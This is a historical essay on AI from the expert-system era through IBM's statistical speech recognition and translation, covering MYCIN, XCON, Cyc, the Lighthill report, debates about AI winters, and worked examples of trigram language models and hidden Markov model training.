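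| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
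| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN clearly performed at the specialists' level, but the study is too small to show that it was better, since it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. The highest score was only 65 per cent largely because the evaluators disagreed. In one of the three cases that MYCIN "lost", four evaluators prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four wanted to add a second drug.

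The study also used summaries that people had already prepared, and did not test whether MYCIN would be useful on a ward. Yu and colleagues did not settle whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible for its advice. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

MYCIN had more influence as a template for other expert systems than as a medical program. The Stanford group removed the medical rules and kept the reasoning program, which they called EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN", so that anybody could load it with rules from another field. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules responsible and went back to the specialists.

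This was difficult even for MYCIN's own team. In emails from February 1976, which the chapter on uncertainty reprints, Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program worse. A Stanford professor had told her that specialists on the East Coast would probably disagree with Stanford's certainty factors.

### XCON

The most famous commercial expert system, XCON, configured computer orders rather than advising experts. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from a long list of parts for its VAX computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part would go. After failing to automate this work with conventional programs, DEC turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, the critic of logic).

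The program, originally called R1, stored descriptions of 420 components, each with about eight properties, such as voltage or the number of slots it needed. A typical rule assigned a disk drive to a data channel if the channel had room, the right type of cable was known, and no drives of a more demanding type were still unassigned. Unlike MYCIN, R1 worked forwards from the order. At each step it applied a rule whose conditions matched the current state, and it seldom had to undo anything.

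John McDermott's *R1* (1980) reports that XCON had 772 rules. Accounts usually say it had 480 at its first release, but *R1* gives 480 as the number of rules McDermott extracted from DEC's experts. McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that a prototype with about 250 rules could configure simple orders correctly in April 1979. By September it had about 750, because special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

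DEC then tested the program on 50 recent orders, and six experts spent an hour or more checking each one. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of these concerned details that human configurers did not normally work out. Regular use began in January 1980. John McDermott thought the choice of computer had been lucky, because DEC's older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He believed that if he had started with the PDP-11, the company would probably never have adopted the program.

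DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* puts the savings from XCON alone at $25 million a year and reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. The two estimates cover different sets of programs, so they may not conflict. Neither comes with a published calculation.

XCON needed constant maintenance. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. DEC developed a new rule language and started rewriting the program in it, mainly to make it easier to maintain. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Even at $150,000 each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, so DEC probably still saved far more than it spent, though a company with a smaller problem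 would not have.

### The boom

XCON convinced many companies that expert systems were profitable. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that IBM had 50 systems running and the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. Startups appeared to sell tools and advice. Software Memories' *AI memories* names Teknowledge, Intellicorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group as the four main ones. John McDermott founded Carnegie Group, and Feigenbaum co-founded three companies.

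Most of the systems were small. According to Software Memories, any product could handle tens of rules and good ones could handle hundreds, but few expert systems ever had thousands. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a rule-based system for preparing the telescope's observations as one of "a very few" that had ever entered operation. That is hard to reconcile with Du Pont's 200, unless the claim covers only large systems.

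Some of the money went on special computers. AI programmers mostly used Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary machines because it constantly created and discarded small pieces of linked data and checked their types. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that these machines also had large displays with windows and suited "exploratory programming", which means working out what a program should do while writing it. This helped knowledge engineers, who could not specify the rules in advance.

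Governments were spending too. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build computers for reasoning and natural language, with software based on logic programming, the approach behind Prolog. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain responded to the competition with the Alvey project, and Europe with the ESPRIT programme.

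In 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency assumed that expert systems, language understanding and computer vision already worked well enough and needed only faster hardware. One of the initiative's main tests was a self-driving vehicle.

### Cyc

Expert systems contained no knowledge outside their own field. Douglas Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, thought the solution was to write down everyday knowledge as well. In the 1970s he had built programs that made discoveries by applying rules of thumb. One of them, Eurisko, won naval war game tournaments in 1981 and 1982, after which the organizers changed the rules to keep it out. Lenat expected that a program with enough general knowledge could learn the rest by reading and invent its own new rules of thumb.

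Douglas Lenat called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and estimated that entering the starting knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. His sponsor was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies formed to compete with Japan.

Communications of the ACM reports that from 1983 Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These figures do not fit well with his estimate that Cyc would take 2,000 person-years. If 400 people had worked on it until MCC gave it up in 1994, they would have put in about 4,400 person-years. At the same cost per person, 2,000 person-years would come to about $230 million. The reported figures probably describe the whole consortium, which had other projects, so $500 million is best read as an upper limit for Cyc.

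Cyc never became able to teach itself by reading. One reason may have been that a single consistent store of everyday knowledge proved impossible to build. Carl Hewitt had made a similar prediction about experts who contradict one another. In 1994 the project moved to a private company, which continued to develop and license it. Cyc eventually had 30 million rules, nearly 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987.

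### The AI winter

In 1984, at the height of the boom, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel at the main American AI conference. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records his opening remarks, in which he described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles would not work. The Fifth Generation would fail, and Japan's government would immediately get out of computing. Every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, and funding for AI would disappear. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", and that he did not think it, or even a milder version, was very likely.

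A milder version of what he predicted happened, about when he said it would. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing money towards high-performance numerical work, although the programme's speech recognition research had gone well. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, but Japan's government did not leave computing. The project had built parallel computers that ran logic programs, but few people outside it used them.

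The expert system industry collapsed, though some firms survived. Mentions of AI in English-language books fell for two decades, and by 2010 they were below a third of their peak. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The slump is accepted as an AI winter, but whether the 1970s were also one is disputed.

The panel had identified some of the causes. Roger Schank said that companies were setting up AI groups faster than anybody could train people for them, and that many of their staff had only read a book on AI. He expected the groups to disappoint, and the companies' presidents to complain to senior people at the Defense Department. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was less worried because he thought government funding was hard to start but likely to continue once it had started.

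The Lisp machine companies were hit first, because by the late 1980s general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well and cost much less. Around that time, Du Pont's head of AI told Time that even the most sophisticated expert systems were available on personal computers. Cheaper hardware hurt the Lisp machine manufacturers but should have helped everyone else by making expert systems cheaper, so it doesn't explain why customers lost interest in the software.

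Maintenance explains much more of it. Companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire specialists to maintain its rules, and the boom had made those specialists expensive. Relational databases came to market at about the same time, also from startups with close links to universities, and became standard in business. Most companies could find people to run a database, but few could develop the skills to maintain an expert system.

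Collecting the knowledge was slow because experts could not simply recite it. John McDermott found that DEC's experts could give a reliable but sparse outline of their work and many details about particular cases, but had no idea how much they knew. They supplied the rest only when they saw the program make a mistake, and Bobrow and Stefik had the same experience at Xerox. There were already alternatives to interviews. In the mid-1970s Ryszard Michalski of the University of Illinois developed a program that learned to diagnose soybean diseases from examples, with 97 per cent accuracy according to Insight. But most companies had no suitable collection of examples.

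The systems were also brittle. They worked well inside their field but failed abruptly outside it. MYCIN could determine that a patient needed no antibiotics, but it could not detect that the patient had a broken leg. Human specialists can fall back on general knowledge in unfamiliar cases, and Cyc was supposed to give programs that knowledge. Without it, people had to write rules for each exception, and every added rule made the next change harder to check.

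In 1988 Feigenbaum was about to publish a book on expert systems in business, which he described as "the adolescence of my technological child". Decades later, according to Communications of the ACM, he still insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. MYCIN is good evidence for this, since it performed comparably to specialists with about 500 rules. XCON counts against the claim, at least for work that keeps changing, because it passed its test with about 750 rules but DEC was still rewriting thousands of them every year.

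## Why symbolic methods stayed dominant for so long

Hand-written symbols had been the main method of AI for about thirty years when the market for expert systems collapsed. Only part of the field used formal logic during that time, although people often summarise those years as early success followed by decades of formal methods.

### What the textbooks taught

The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, counted seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Universities most often chose the one by Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory. Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, which people now associate with neural networks, but he never mentioned neural networks in his book. Elaine Rich, who published its main rival in 1983, dismissed them in two sentences. She wrote that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network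 had met "with any degree of success".

Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 textbook on pattern recognition is an exception on Haigh's list. It is largely about statistical methods for sorting things into categories, and it covers the perceptron's training rule. But it became a standard work in pattern recognition, while the textbooks competing for use in AI courses by 1983 (Winston's, Rich's and one by Nils Nilsson) all focused on symbolic methods.

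Nilsson emphasised logic, but the field as a whole did not. In 1978 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, recommended an optional AI course on knowledge representation, search and system architecture. Logic is one way to represent knowledge, along with frames and production rules. Haigh found that the textbooks mostly described specialised programs in detail, few of which anyone had used outside a demonstration.

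The field was also symbolic partly by definition. In a 2023 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh compares the name to a brand that covered only symbolic work from the 1970s to the 1990s, while people who trained networks called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning. He thinks whether a project counted as AI depended more on its people, institution and funder than on its technical content. John McCarthy wrote that he had invented the name partly to avoid being associated with cybernetics and its founder, Norbert Wiener. Anyone who looks only at work called AI will therefore find symbolic methods, but the name doesn't explain why symbolic groups kept most of the students, money and prestige.

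### The Lighthill report

The best-known attack on these groups came from Britain. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, which funded much of British university research, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. He finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

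Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and "Building Robots", which covered programs and machines that imitate human abilities in a small world such as a chessboard or a table of blocks. He thought the purpose of building robots was to connect the other two areas. He found respectable progress in those two, but he thought the robot builders had failed and that AI was therefore not really one field.

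Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program with a large store of facts has to consider ways of combining them. With 100 facts there are 161,700 possible groups of three, and with 1,000 facts there are about 166 million. He reported that in theorem proving this growth had quickly cancelled out the gains from faster computers. Researchers were turning from logic to heuristics, and he added that axioms were an awkward way to represent knowledge in practical programs.

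Lighthill did not think heuristics could save the original ambition, because they consist of what people already know about a problem. His main example was chess, where the best programs played like a good amateur at an English county club. They looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had designed, so he credited those people with the intelligence and the computer only with speed. Programs such as DENDRAL worked in narrow fields where people had supplied detailed knowledge, but he saw no sign that these successes would lead to a general problem solver.

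Edward Feigenbaum was saying something close to this about knowledge at the time, but he drew a much more cheerful conclusion. Lighthill was also right that nobody would build a general system in the twentieth century. He was less reliable on learning from examples. He thought machines could learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach". He blamed the combinatorial explosion for the limit on speech, but the Viterbi algorithm, published in 1967, avoids it by finding the best path through a sequence without listing all the paths.

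The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that research on the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour had its own aims and did not need to be justified as a bridge between two other subjects. John McCarthy wrote more bluntly in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that anybody who took the three categories seriously would find that "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". Yet the categories may have come from an AI researcher. In the mid-1960s Donald Michie, who led the best-known British AI group, at Edinburgh, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with a question mark on the bar joining the two ends. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, thinks Lighthill must have copied this picture, directly or indirectly.

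Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar, who worked through Lighthill's papers, is more cautious. He found that the council had given a preliminary steer to a supposedly independent report, but also that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost, and Edinburgh had been pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had allowed the university to reorganise its AI work "while Michie moved to the sidelines", which he clearly regarded as a success. The council's steer probably agreed with his own opinions.

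### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

According to the usual account, Lighthill's report and new limits on American military research ended the first AI boom, and the first AI winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, traces the trouble to promises such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec recalled that people who had promised ARPA too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. He said ARPA then decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing".

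Section 203 of the US Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969), usually called the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* dates this limit to 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, but it became law in November 1969, so the report could not have caused it. The rule disqualified some projects, and GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by Congress's auditors, discusses what would happen to their equipment. The US Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (1970) set a looser test for research that contractors had chosen themselves, which needed only "a potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

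In Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes that there was a first AI winter, mainly by citing the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Between those last two dates, membership grew about 23 per cent a year, during what should have been the worst of the winter. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

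Some of SIGART's growth must reflect the growth of computer science, since American universities awarded more than six times as many bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1980–81 as ten years earlier. But the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was growing relative to other specialities. The figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not fall, but much weaker evidence about funding, because joining a society is cheap and most members did not work in laboratories that depended on ARPA.

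The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) is more useful on funding. It reports that the flow of ARPA's AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", but that ARPA demanded more interim reports and more tangible results. Moravec could still be right about particular contracts. In 1971, for example, ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding, but it later cancelled the planned five-year follow-up. The cancellation would have badly hurt a group that had already hired people for the follow-up.

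In the United States, some prominent laboratories had a harder time while the field around them grew, so "winter" seems too strong a word. It is a fairer word for Britain, where a later introduction to the Lighthill report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

AI's troubles in Britain and the United States did little to move researchers towards statistics. Lighthill had been as dismissive of learning machines as of robots, and ARPA wanted practical results, which expert systems offered soonest.

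### Results, money and teachers

Symbolic methods may have stayed dominant simply because symbolic programs did the most impressive things. By 1972 people could read a long conversation with SHRDLU, and even Lighthill praised it. Few public demonstrations of learning machines were comparable. Lighthill found that work on pattern recognition could not yet compete with conventional engineering, and that even recognizing printed characters had proved surprisingly difficult.

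Learning machines were arguably more useful than symbolic programs. Telephone modems used adaptive filters, each of them a single trained unit, when hardly any symbolic AI program had left the laboratory. But SHRDLU, a symbolic program that talked about blocks, seemed to be thinking in a way that a filter cancelling distortion on a telephone line did not. This is a good explanation of why students and journalists were drawn to symbolic AI, but a weaker one of why experts stayed with it after SHRDLU's methods had failed to spread.

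Money and teaching also help explain why symbolic methods stayed dominant. AI research at MIT began in 1957, when McCarthy and Marvin Minsky got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in return for helping to supervise six graduate students. ARPA opened its computing office in 1962 and greatly expanded this work. Project MAC, MIT's ARPA programme on shared computers, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI.

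ARPA awarded this money without formal competition, and the people involved knew one another well. J. C. R. Licklider, the computing office's first director, had taught at MIT. He funded MIT heavily, went back there to run Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA. According to Haigh, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford.

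Eight people wrote the seven textbooks from the 1970s. All of them had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctoral theses under Minsky. At the main international AI conference in 1977, which had nearly 1,000 registrants, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy or Simon's intellectual descendants.

ARPA's funding is only part of the explanation. ARPA did not require symbolic methods. Licklider's office also supported pattern recognition, and the speech programme paid for a statistical recogniser at Carnegie Mellon. Duda and Hart worked at the Stanford Research Institute, an ARPA-funded laboratory, when they published their statistical textbook. The field's founders had also chosen symbolic methods before the large grants arrived. Minsky wrote his 1954 doctoral thesis on neural networks, but by 1962 he was working on heuristic programs. Concentrated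 funding therefore helps explain why symbolic methods lasted, since students learned what their professors did, but not why the professors chose them.

### The prestige of hard problems

In the early 1970s theorists defined the combinatorial explosion precisely. Some problems have answers that are easy to check, even though nobody knows a fast way to find them. One is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking one assignment takes little time, but the number of possible assignments doubles with each added variable.

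A problem is NP-complete if its answers are easy to check and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are easy to check. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, and in 1972 Richard Karp listed 21 such problems, including satisfiability. Most theorists believe that no fast method exists for any of them. Most of AI's key problems turned out to be, in Michael Wooldridge's words, NP-complete "or worse".

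Mathematical analysis became more prestigious in computer science. Four AI researchers were among the winners of the first ten Turing Awards, computing's highest prize. After Newell and Simon won in 1975, no AI researcher won until 1994, while nine theorists won in that time. Ambitious AI researchers could see that computer scientists now respected theorems. Work such as Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman's, on how reasoning becomes harder to compute as a language becomes more expressive, suited that taste well.

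Computational complexity theory is a weak explanation for why symbolic AI stayed dominant. Its results were especially discouraging for symbolic AI, which relied mainly on search. The theory also came too late to explain the choices of the 1950s and 1960s, and prestige moved away from AI altogether. It probably did help logic keep its place within AI, because researchers who used logic could state exactly which problems they had solved and how long the worst case would take.

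### Too little computing and too little data

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that scarce computing forced researchers to use symbols. His example is a traffic light. A driver at a junction can't calculate the path of every car and pedestrian, so the light reduces the scene to red, yellow or green, and the driver reasons from that. In his account, early computers similarly had too little memory and speed for a detailed model of the world, so programmers used a few symbols and made up for the missing detail with explicit reasoning. He expects explicit reasoning to matter less to machines as they become able to hold richer models.

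This fits SHRDLU, whose objects had only a shape, a size, a colour and a position. It also fits the limited memory of the machines. The original processor in the DEC-10 family, which most American AI researchers used, could address 262,144 words of memory, enough for about 1.3 million characters of text. The Brown Corpus, with its million words of English, would have needed roughly four times that. A program could have read the corpus from tape and counted its words, but it would have had little memory for the counts.

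Sun's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't test it against the history. Several historical facts count against it. Symbolic programs also needed a lot of computing. Lighthill noted that a large computer had been only just sufficient for SHRDLU's slow conversation about a table top. As computers improved, chess programmers mostly used the extra speed to search more positions, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion that way. So for decades faster machines made explicit search more useful, at least in chess, which is the opposite of what Sun would expect. MIT and Stanford also had better computers than almost any other university but did not use them for learning.

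Small computers limited both symbolic methods and learning, but symbolic methods could be useful at a small scale. MYCIN was worth testing with 200 rules, and a doctor could supply each one in conversation. A statistical model of word pairs trained on a few thousand sentences is close to useless, and before the 1980s few people had much more text than that in a form a computer could read.

IBM's speech group was an exception. It had both large machines and plenty of text, and it chose statistical methods in the 1970s, but they were still too slow for practical use. The National Research Council describes an IBM program from the late 1970s with a vocabulary of 1,000 words that took roughly an hour on a System/370 mainframe to decode one spoken sentence. Keeping up with a speaker who takes four seconds per sentence would have required a computer 900 times faster, an improvement that takes about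 twenty years if computers double in speed every two years.

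## Speech recognition and translation by counting, 1971–1993

IBM took up speech recognition because its managers feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 award speech, Jelinek recalls that somebody suggested speech as a task that would use a lot of computing power. A task force recommended a research group, which started work in early 1972. According to *Communications of the ACM*, IBM also faced growing competition from minicomputers and saw speech as a possible new market for its mainframes.

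Frederick Jelinek taught information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, at Cornell University. He had neglected to arrange work for the summer of 1972, so he telephoned a former colleague at IBM. Within weeks he was running the speech group, whose work people at IBM did not consider AI. IBM lent him three linguists, but only four of the group's early members knew anything about speech.

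### The noisy channel

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that has passed through a noisy line. The speaker begins with a string of words $W$, which the voice, the air and the microphone turn into a recorded sound $A$. The recogniser looks for the words that are most probable given the sound. By Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability,

$$P(W \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(A)}$$

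The recording is the same whichever words the program considers, so $P(A)$ does not affect the choice, and the program can look for

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

This means "the $W$ that makes the product largest". The first factor, which IBM's researchers called the acoustic model, is the chance that these words would produce this sound. The second, which they called the language model, is the chance that anybody would say these words.

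Jelinek's group expected the language model to come from English grammar. One of the linguists, Stan Petrick, told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. Instead, the group followed a suggestion from John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, and used trigrams, which estimate the probability of each word from the two words before it.

Suppose somebody dictates "Please send the mail" and a cough blurs the last word. In this table, which uses invented numbers, "send the" occurs 500 times in the training text.

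| Candidate | Chance of this sound, given the word | Times the word follows "send the" | Chance of the word after "send the" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nail | 0.006 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.000012 |
| mail | 0.004 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.00032 |
| male | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the sound alone the program would choose "nail". With the language model, "mail" wins by about 27 to one.

The zero for "male" is a problem, because the program could never recognise "Please send the male nurse". Jelinek's group fixed this by smoothing, which mixes the trigram frequency with the frequencies of word pairs and single words:

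$$P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \lambda_3 f(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \lambda_2 f(w_3 \mid w_2) + \lambda_1 f(w_3)$$

Each $f$ is a frequency in the training text, and the weights $\lambda$ add up to 1. In this example, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "male" makes up 0.0005 of the words that follow "the" and 0.0001 of all words, its probability after "send the" is now 0.00016. The corresponding figures for "mail" are 0.002 and 0.0002, and its probability is 0.0486, about 300 times that of "male".

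Then the speaker says "nurse". Suppose "nurse" follows "the male" 10 per cent of the time and "male" 4 per cent of the time, never follows "mail", and makes up 0.00005 of all words. Its smoothed probability is 0.072 after "the male" and 0.000005 after "the mail", a ratio of about 14,400 to one. This outweighs the earlier lead for "mail", and "send the male nurse" wins by about 47 to one. The program therefore can't choose each word as it arrives. IBM's recogniser handled this with a version of the Viterbi algorithm.

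A trigram model ignores everything more than two words back. Church (2007), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, repeats Chomsky's example of a sentence that begins "The man who said that", continues with a whole clause and ends "is arriving today". The verb must agree with "man", however long the clause is. Church accepts this objection to trigram models, but reports that attempts to handle such rare long-distance links usually broke more cases than they fixed.

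### Hidden Markov models

The acoustic model has to allow for variation in how a word is pronounced each time. IBM's program converted a recording into 100 symbols a second, each standing for one of 200 typical sounds, so saying "mail" slowly produced a longer string of symbols than saying it quickly.

A hidden Markov model handles this with a chain of states. A model of "mail" might have one state for each of the word's three sounds. In each state the model produces a symbol, according to that state's probabilities, and then either stays there or moves to the next. If the speaker drawls the vowel, the model stays longer in the middle state. The states are hidden because the recording contains only the symbols, and the model is "Markov" because its next move depends only on its present state. The statistical taggers described earlier have the same structure, with parts of speech as hidden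 states and words as symbols.

Training such a model looks circular, because the program needs the probabilities to work out which state probably produced each symbol, and it needs the states to set the probabilities by counting. The mathematician Leonard Baum and his colleagues found a way to start with neither. The program guesses the probabilities, uses them to estimate the hidden states, re-estimates the probabilities from those states, and repeats. Statisticians call this the EM algorithm.

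In a small example, a word has two states and a recording of it has three symbols, X X Y. The first state must have produced the first symbol and the second state the last, so the only uncertainty is which state produced the middle X. The initial guess is that the first state produces X 60 per cent of the time and Y 40 per cent, and that the second state does the reverse. Staying in a state and moving on are assumed to be equally likely throughout, to keep the arithmetic short.

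If the first state produced the middle X, the three symbols have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. If the second state produced it, the probability is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144. The first case accounts for 60 per cent of the total, so the program assigns 0.6 of that X to the first state and 0.4 to the second.

The procedure then counts the X's and Y's assigned to each state. The first state has 1.6 X's and no Y, so its probability of producing X becomes 1. The second has 0.4 of an X and one Y, so its probability of producing Y rises to 1/1.4, or 71 per cent. With these new probabilities, the chance that the first state produced the middle X rises from 60 to 78 per cent, and it rises again in the next round. No round makes the recordings less probable under the model. The procedure can still end at a solution that is better than those near it but not necessarily the best overall, so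 the starting guess can matter.

### ARPA's rival projects

ARPA began a speech programme in 1971 with Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider as its main supporters. It paid several laboratories to build programs that would understand speech as well as transcribe it. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a chapter of an online history, gives the 1976 targets as a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, an artificial grammar, cooperative speakers in a quiet room, and a "semantic error" below 10 per cent. A program made a semantic error if its interpretation would have led to the wrong action, so a misheard word did not count as an error if the program still got the request right.

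This scoring suited researchers who wanted to use knowledge of grammar and of the subject being discussed. Most of the contractors matched speech against stored templates, stretched or squeezed in time to fit, and added hand-written rules. The exception was Dragon, a system based on hidden Markov models that Jim and Janet Baker built as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. Jelinek thought Dragon was clearly the best recogniser in the programme and Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, the second best. He was not neutral, since IBM attended the meetings without competing and hired the Bakers before they had their doctorates. ARPA declared that the programme had met its goals.

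IBM's first task was also artificial. People sat in a soundproof room and read sentences that a small grammar had generated at random, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Jelinek's group measured difficulty by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the recogniser has to choose between at each point, which was about 7 for this grammar. IBM's group stood out at this stage because its program learned its probabilities from recordings.

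### Where the text came from

To work with natural sentences, the group needed a large amount of machine-readable English. *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), a talk by group members Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, describes the search. The group first wanted natural sentences that used only 1,000 different words. IBM's own manuals used too many, and so did the Voice of America's broadcasts in "Basic English", whose official count of 850 words excluded names and most word endings. Typists then copied about a million words of children's books, such as the Hardy Boys and *Tom Sawyer*, but the vocabulary was again too large. The group finally got about a million and a half words of suitable sentences from a collection of patents on lasers.

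When the group wanted larger vocabularies, it took text from any source it could. The Associated Press news wire provided 20 million words, and a publisher of Braille books provided 60 million. An oil company that was worried about handing over whole documents supplied only a sorted list of every 11-word sequence in them, but let the group compress the list however it liked. Because almost every sequence was unique, the group compressed the list by joining the overlapping sequences, which restored the original text.

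The largest collection of English text came from the antitrust suit that the US Justice Department brought against IBM in 1969 and dropped 13 years later. During the case, hundreds of IBM's keypunch operators typed the depositions onto cards, producing about 100 million words, a hundred times the size of the Brown Corpus. Cocke tested whether a collection was broad enough by looking for "hacksaw", "pickle" and a third word that Mercer had forgotten by 2013, and only the depositions contained all three.

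Few university groups could have assembled a comparable collection of text. The method was published and fairly simple, but the text was a by-product of a very large company's major legal dispute.

### Tangora and the linguists

Around 1978 the group set out to recognise sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a 5,000-word vocabulary, fast enough to keep up with the speaker. By 1984 it had essentially done so. The system was called Tangora, after a typist who had reached 147 words a minute in 1923. Users had to train it on their own voice and pause between words.

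According to a less flattering account in Communications of the ACM, a mainframe in 1984 had to work overnight on each sentence. Jelinek's version is more believable, since he ran the project and had promised his managers this speed by that date. An IBM program of the late 1970s had needed about an hour per sentence, so the improvement was large. Part of it came from array processors, which do the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The pauses between words also made the problem easier, because the program no longer had to guess where each word ended.

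The best-known remark from this period is a joke about linguists that appears to come from a talk Frederick Jelinek gave in December 1988, at a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, on evaluating language programs. His words there were "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves". *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* (Juang and Rabiner, 2011) gives the joke as "Every time I fire a linguist, my payroll goes down" and the recogniser's performance goes up. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook has a milder version in which a linguist leaves the group.

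*very sad news* (2010), a blog post written just after Jelinek's death, reports that he had denied in 2009 that any such thing happened. In his published speech he says only that the three linguists on loan returned to their own department at about the time IBM hired the Bakers. He titled a 2004 lecture "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists". In 1987 his group paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammatical structure of a large number of English sentences by hand. The group wanted quantity more than quality, and preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists because it expected their mistakes to cancel out.

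### Translation from the records of a parliament

Canadian law requires Hansard, the record of parliament's proceedings, to be kept in English and French. Cocke heard about the computer-readable version from a stranger on a plane. According to Brown and Mercer, the group first tried to learn translation from it while Jelinek was on holiday in Cape Cod, and told him by phone that everything was on schedule. Jelinek remembered choosing translation with Mercer on their walks after lunch. Both stories may be true. Jelinek was enthusiastic when he saw the results.

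The formula is the one for speech with different letters. To translate a French sentence $F$, the program looks for the English sentence

$$\hat{E} = \arg\max_E \; P(F \mid E)\,P(E)$$

This treats the French speaker as someone who thought in English but spoke in French. Nobody believed that, but the reversal is useful because a model that went straight from French to English would have to produce good English by itself. With two factors, the translation model only has to give high scores to English sentences with roughly the right words, and the language model then gives high scores to those that are good English.

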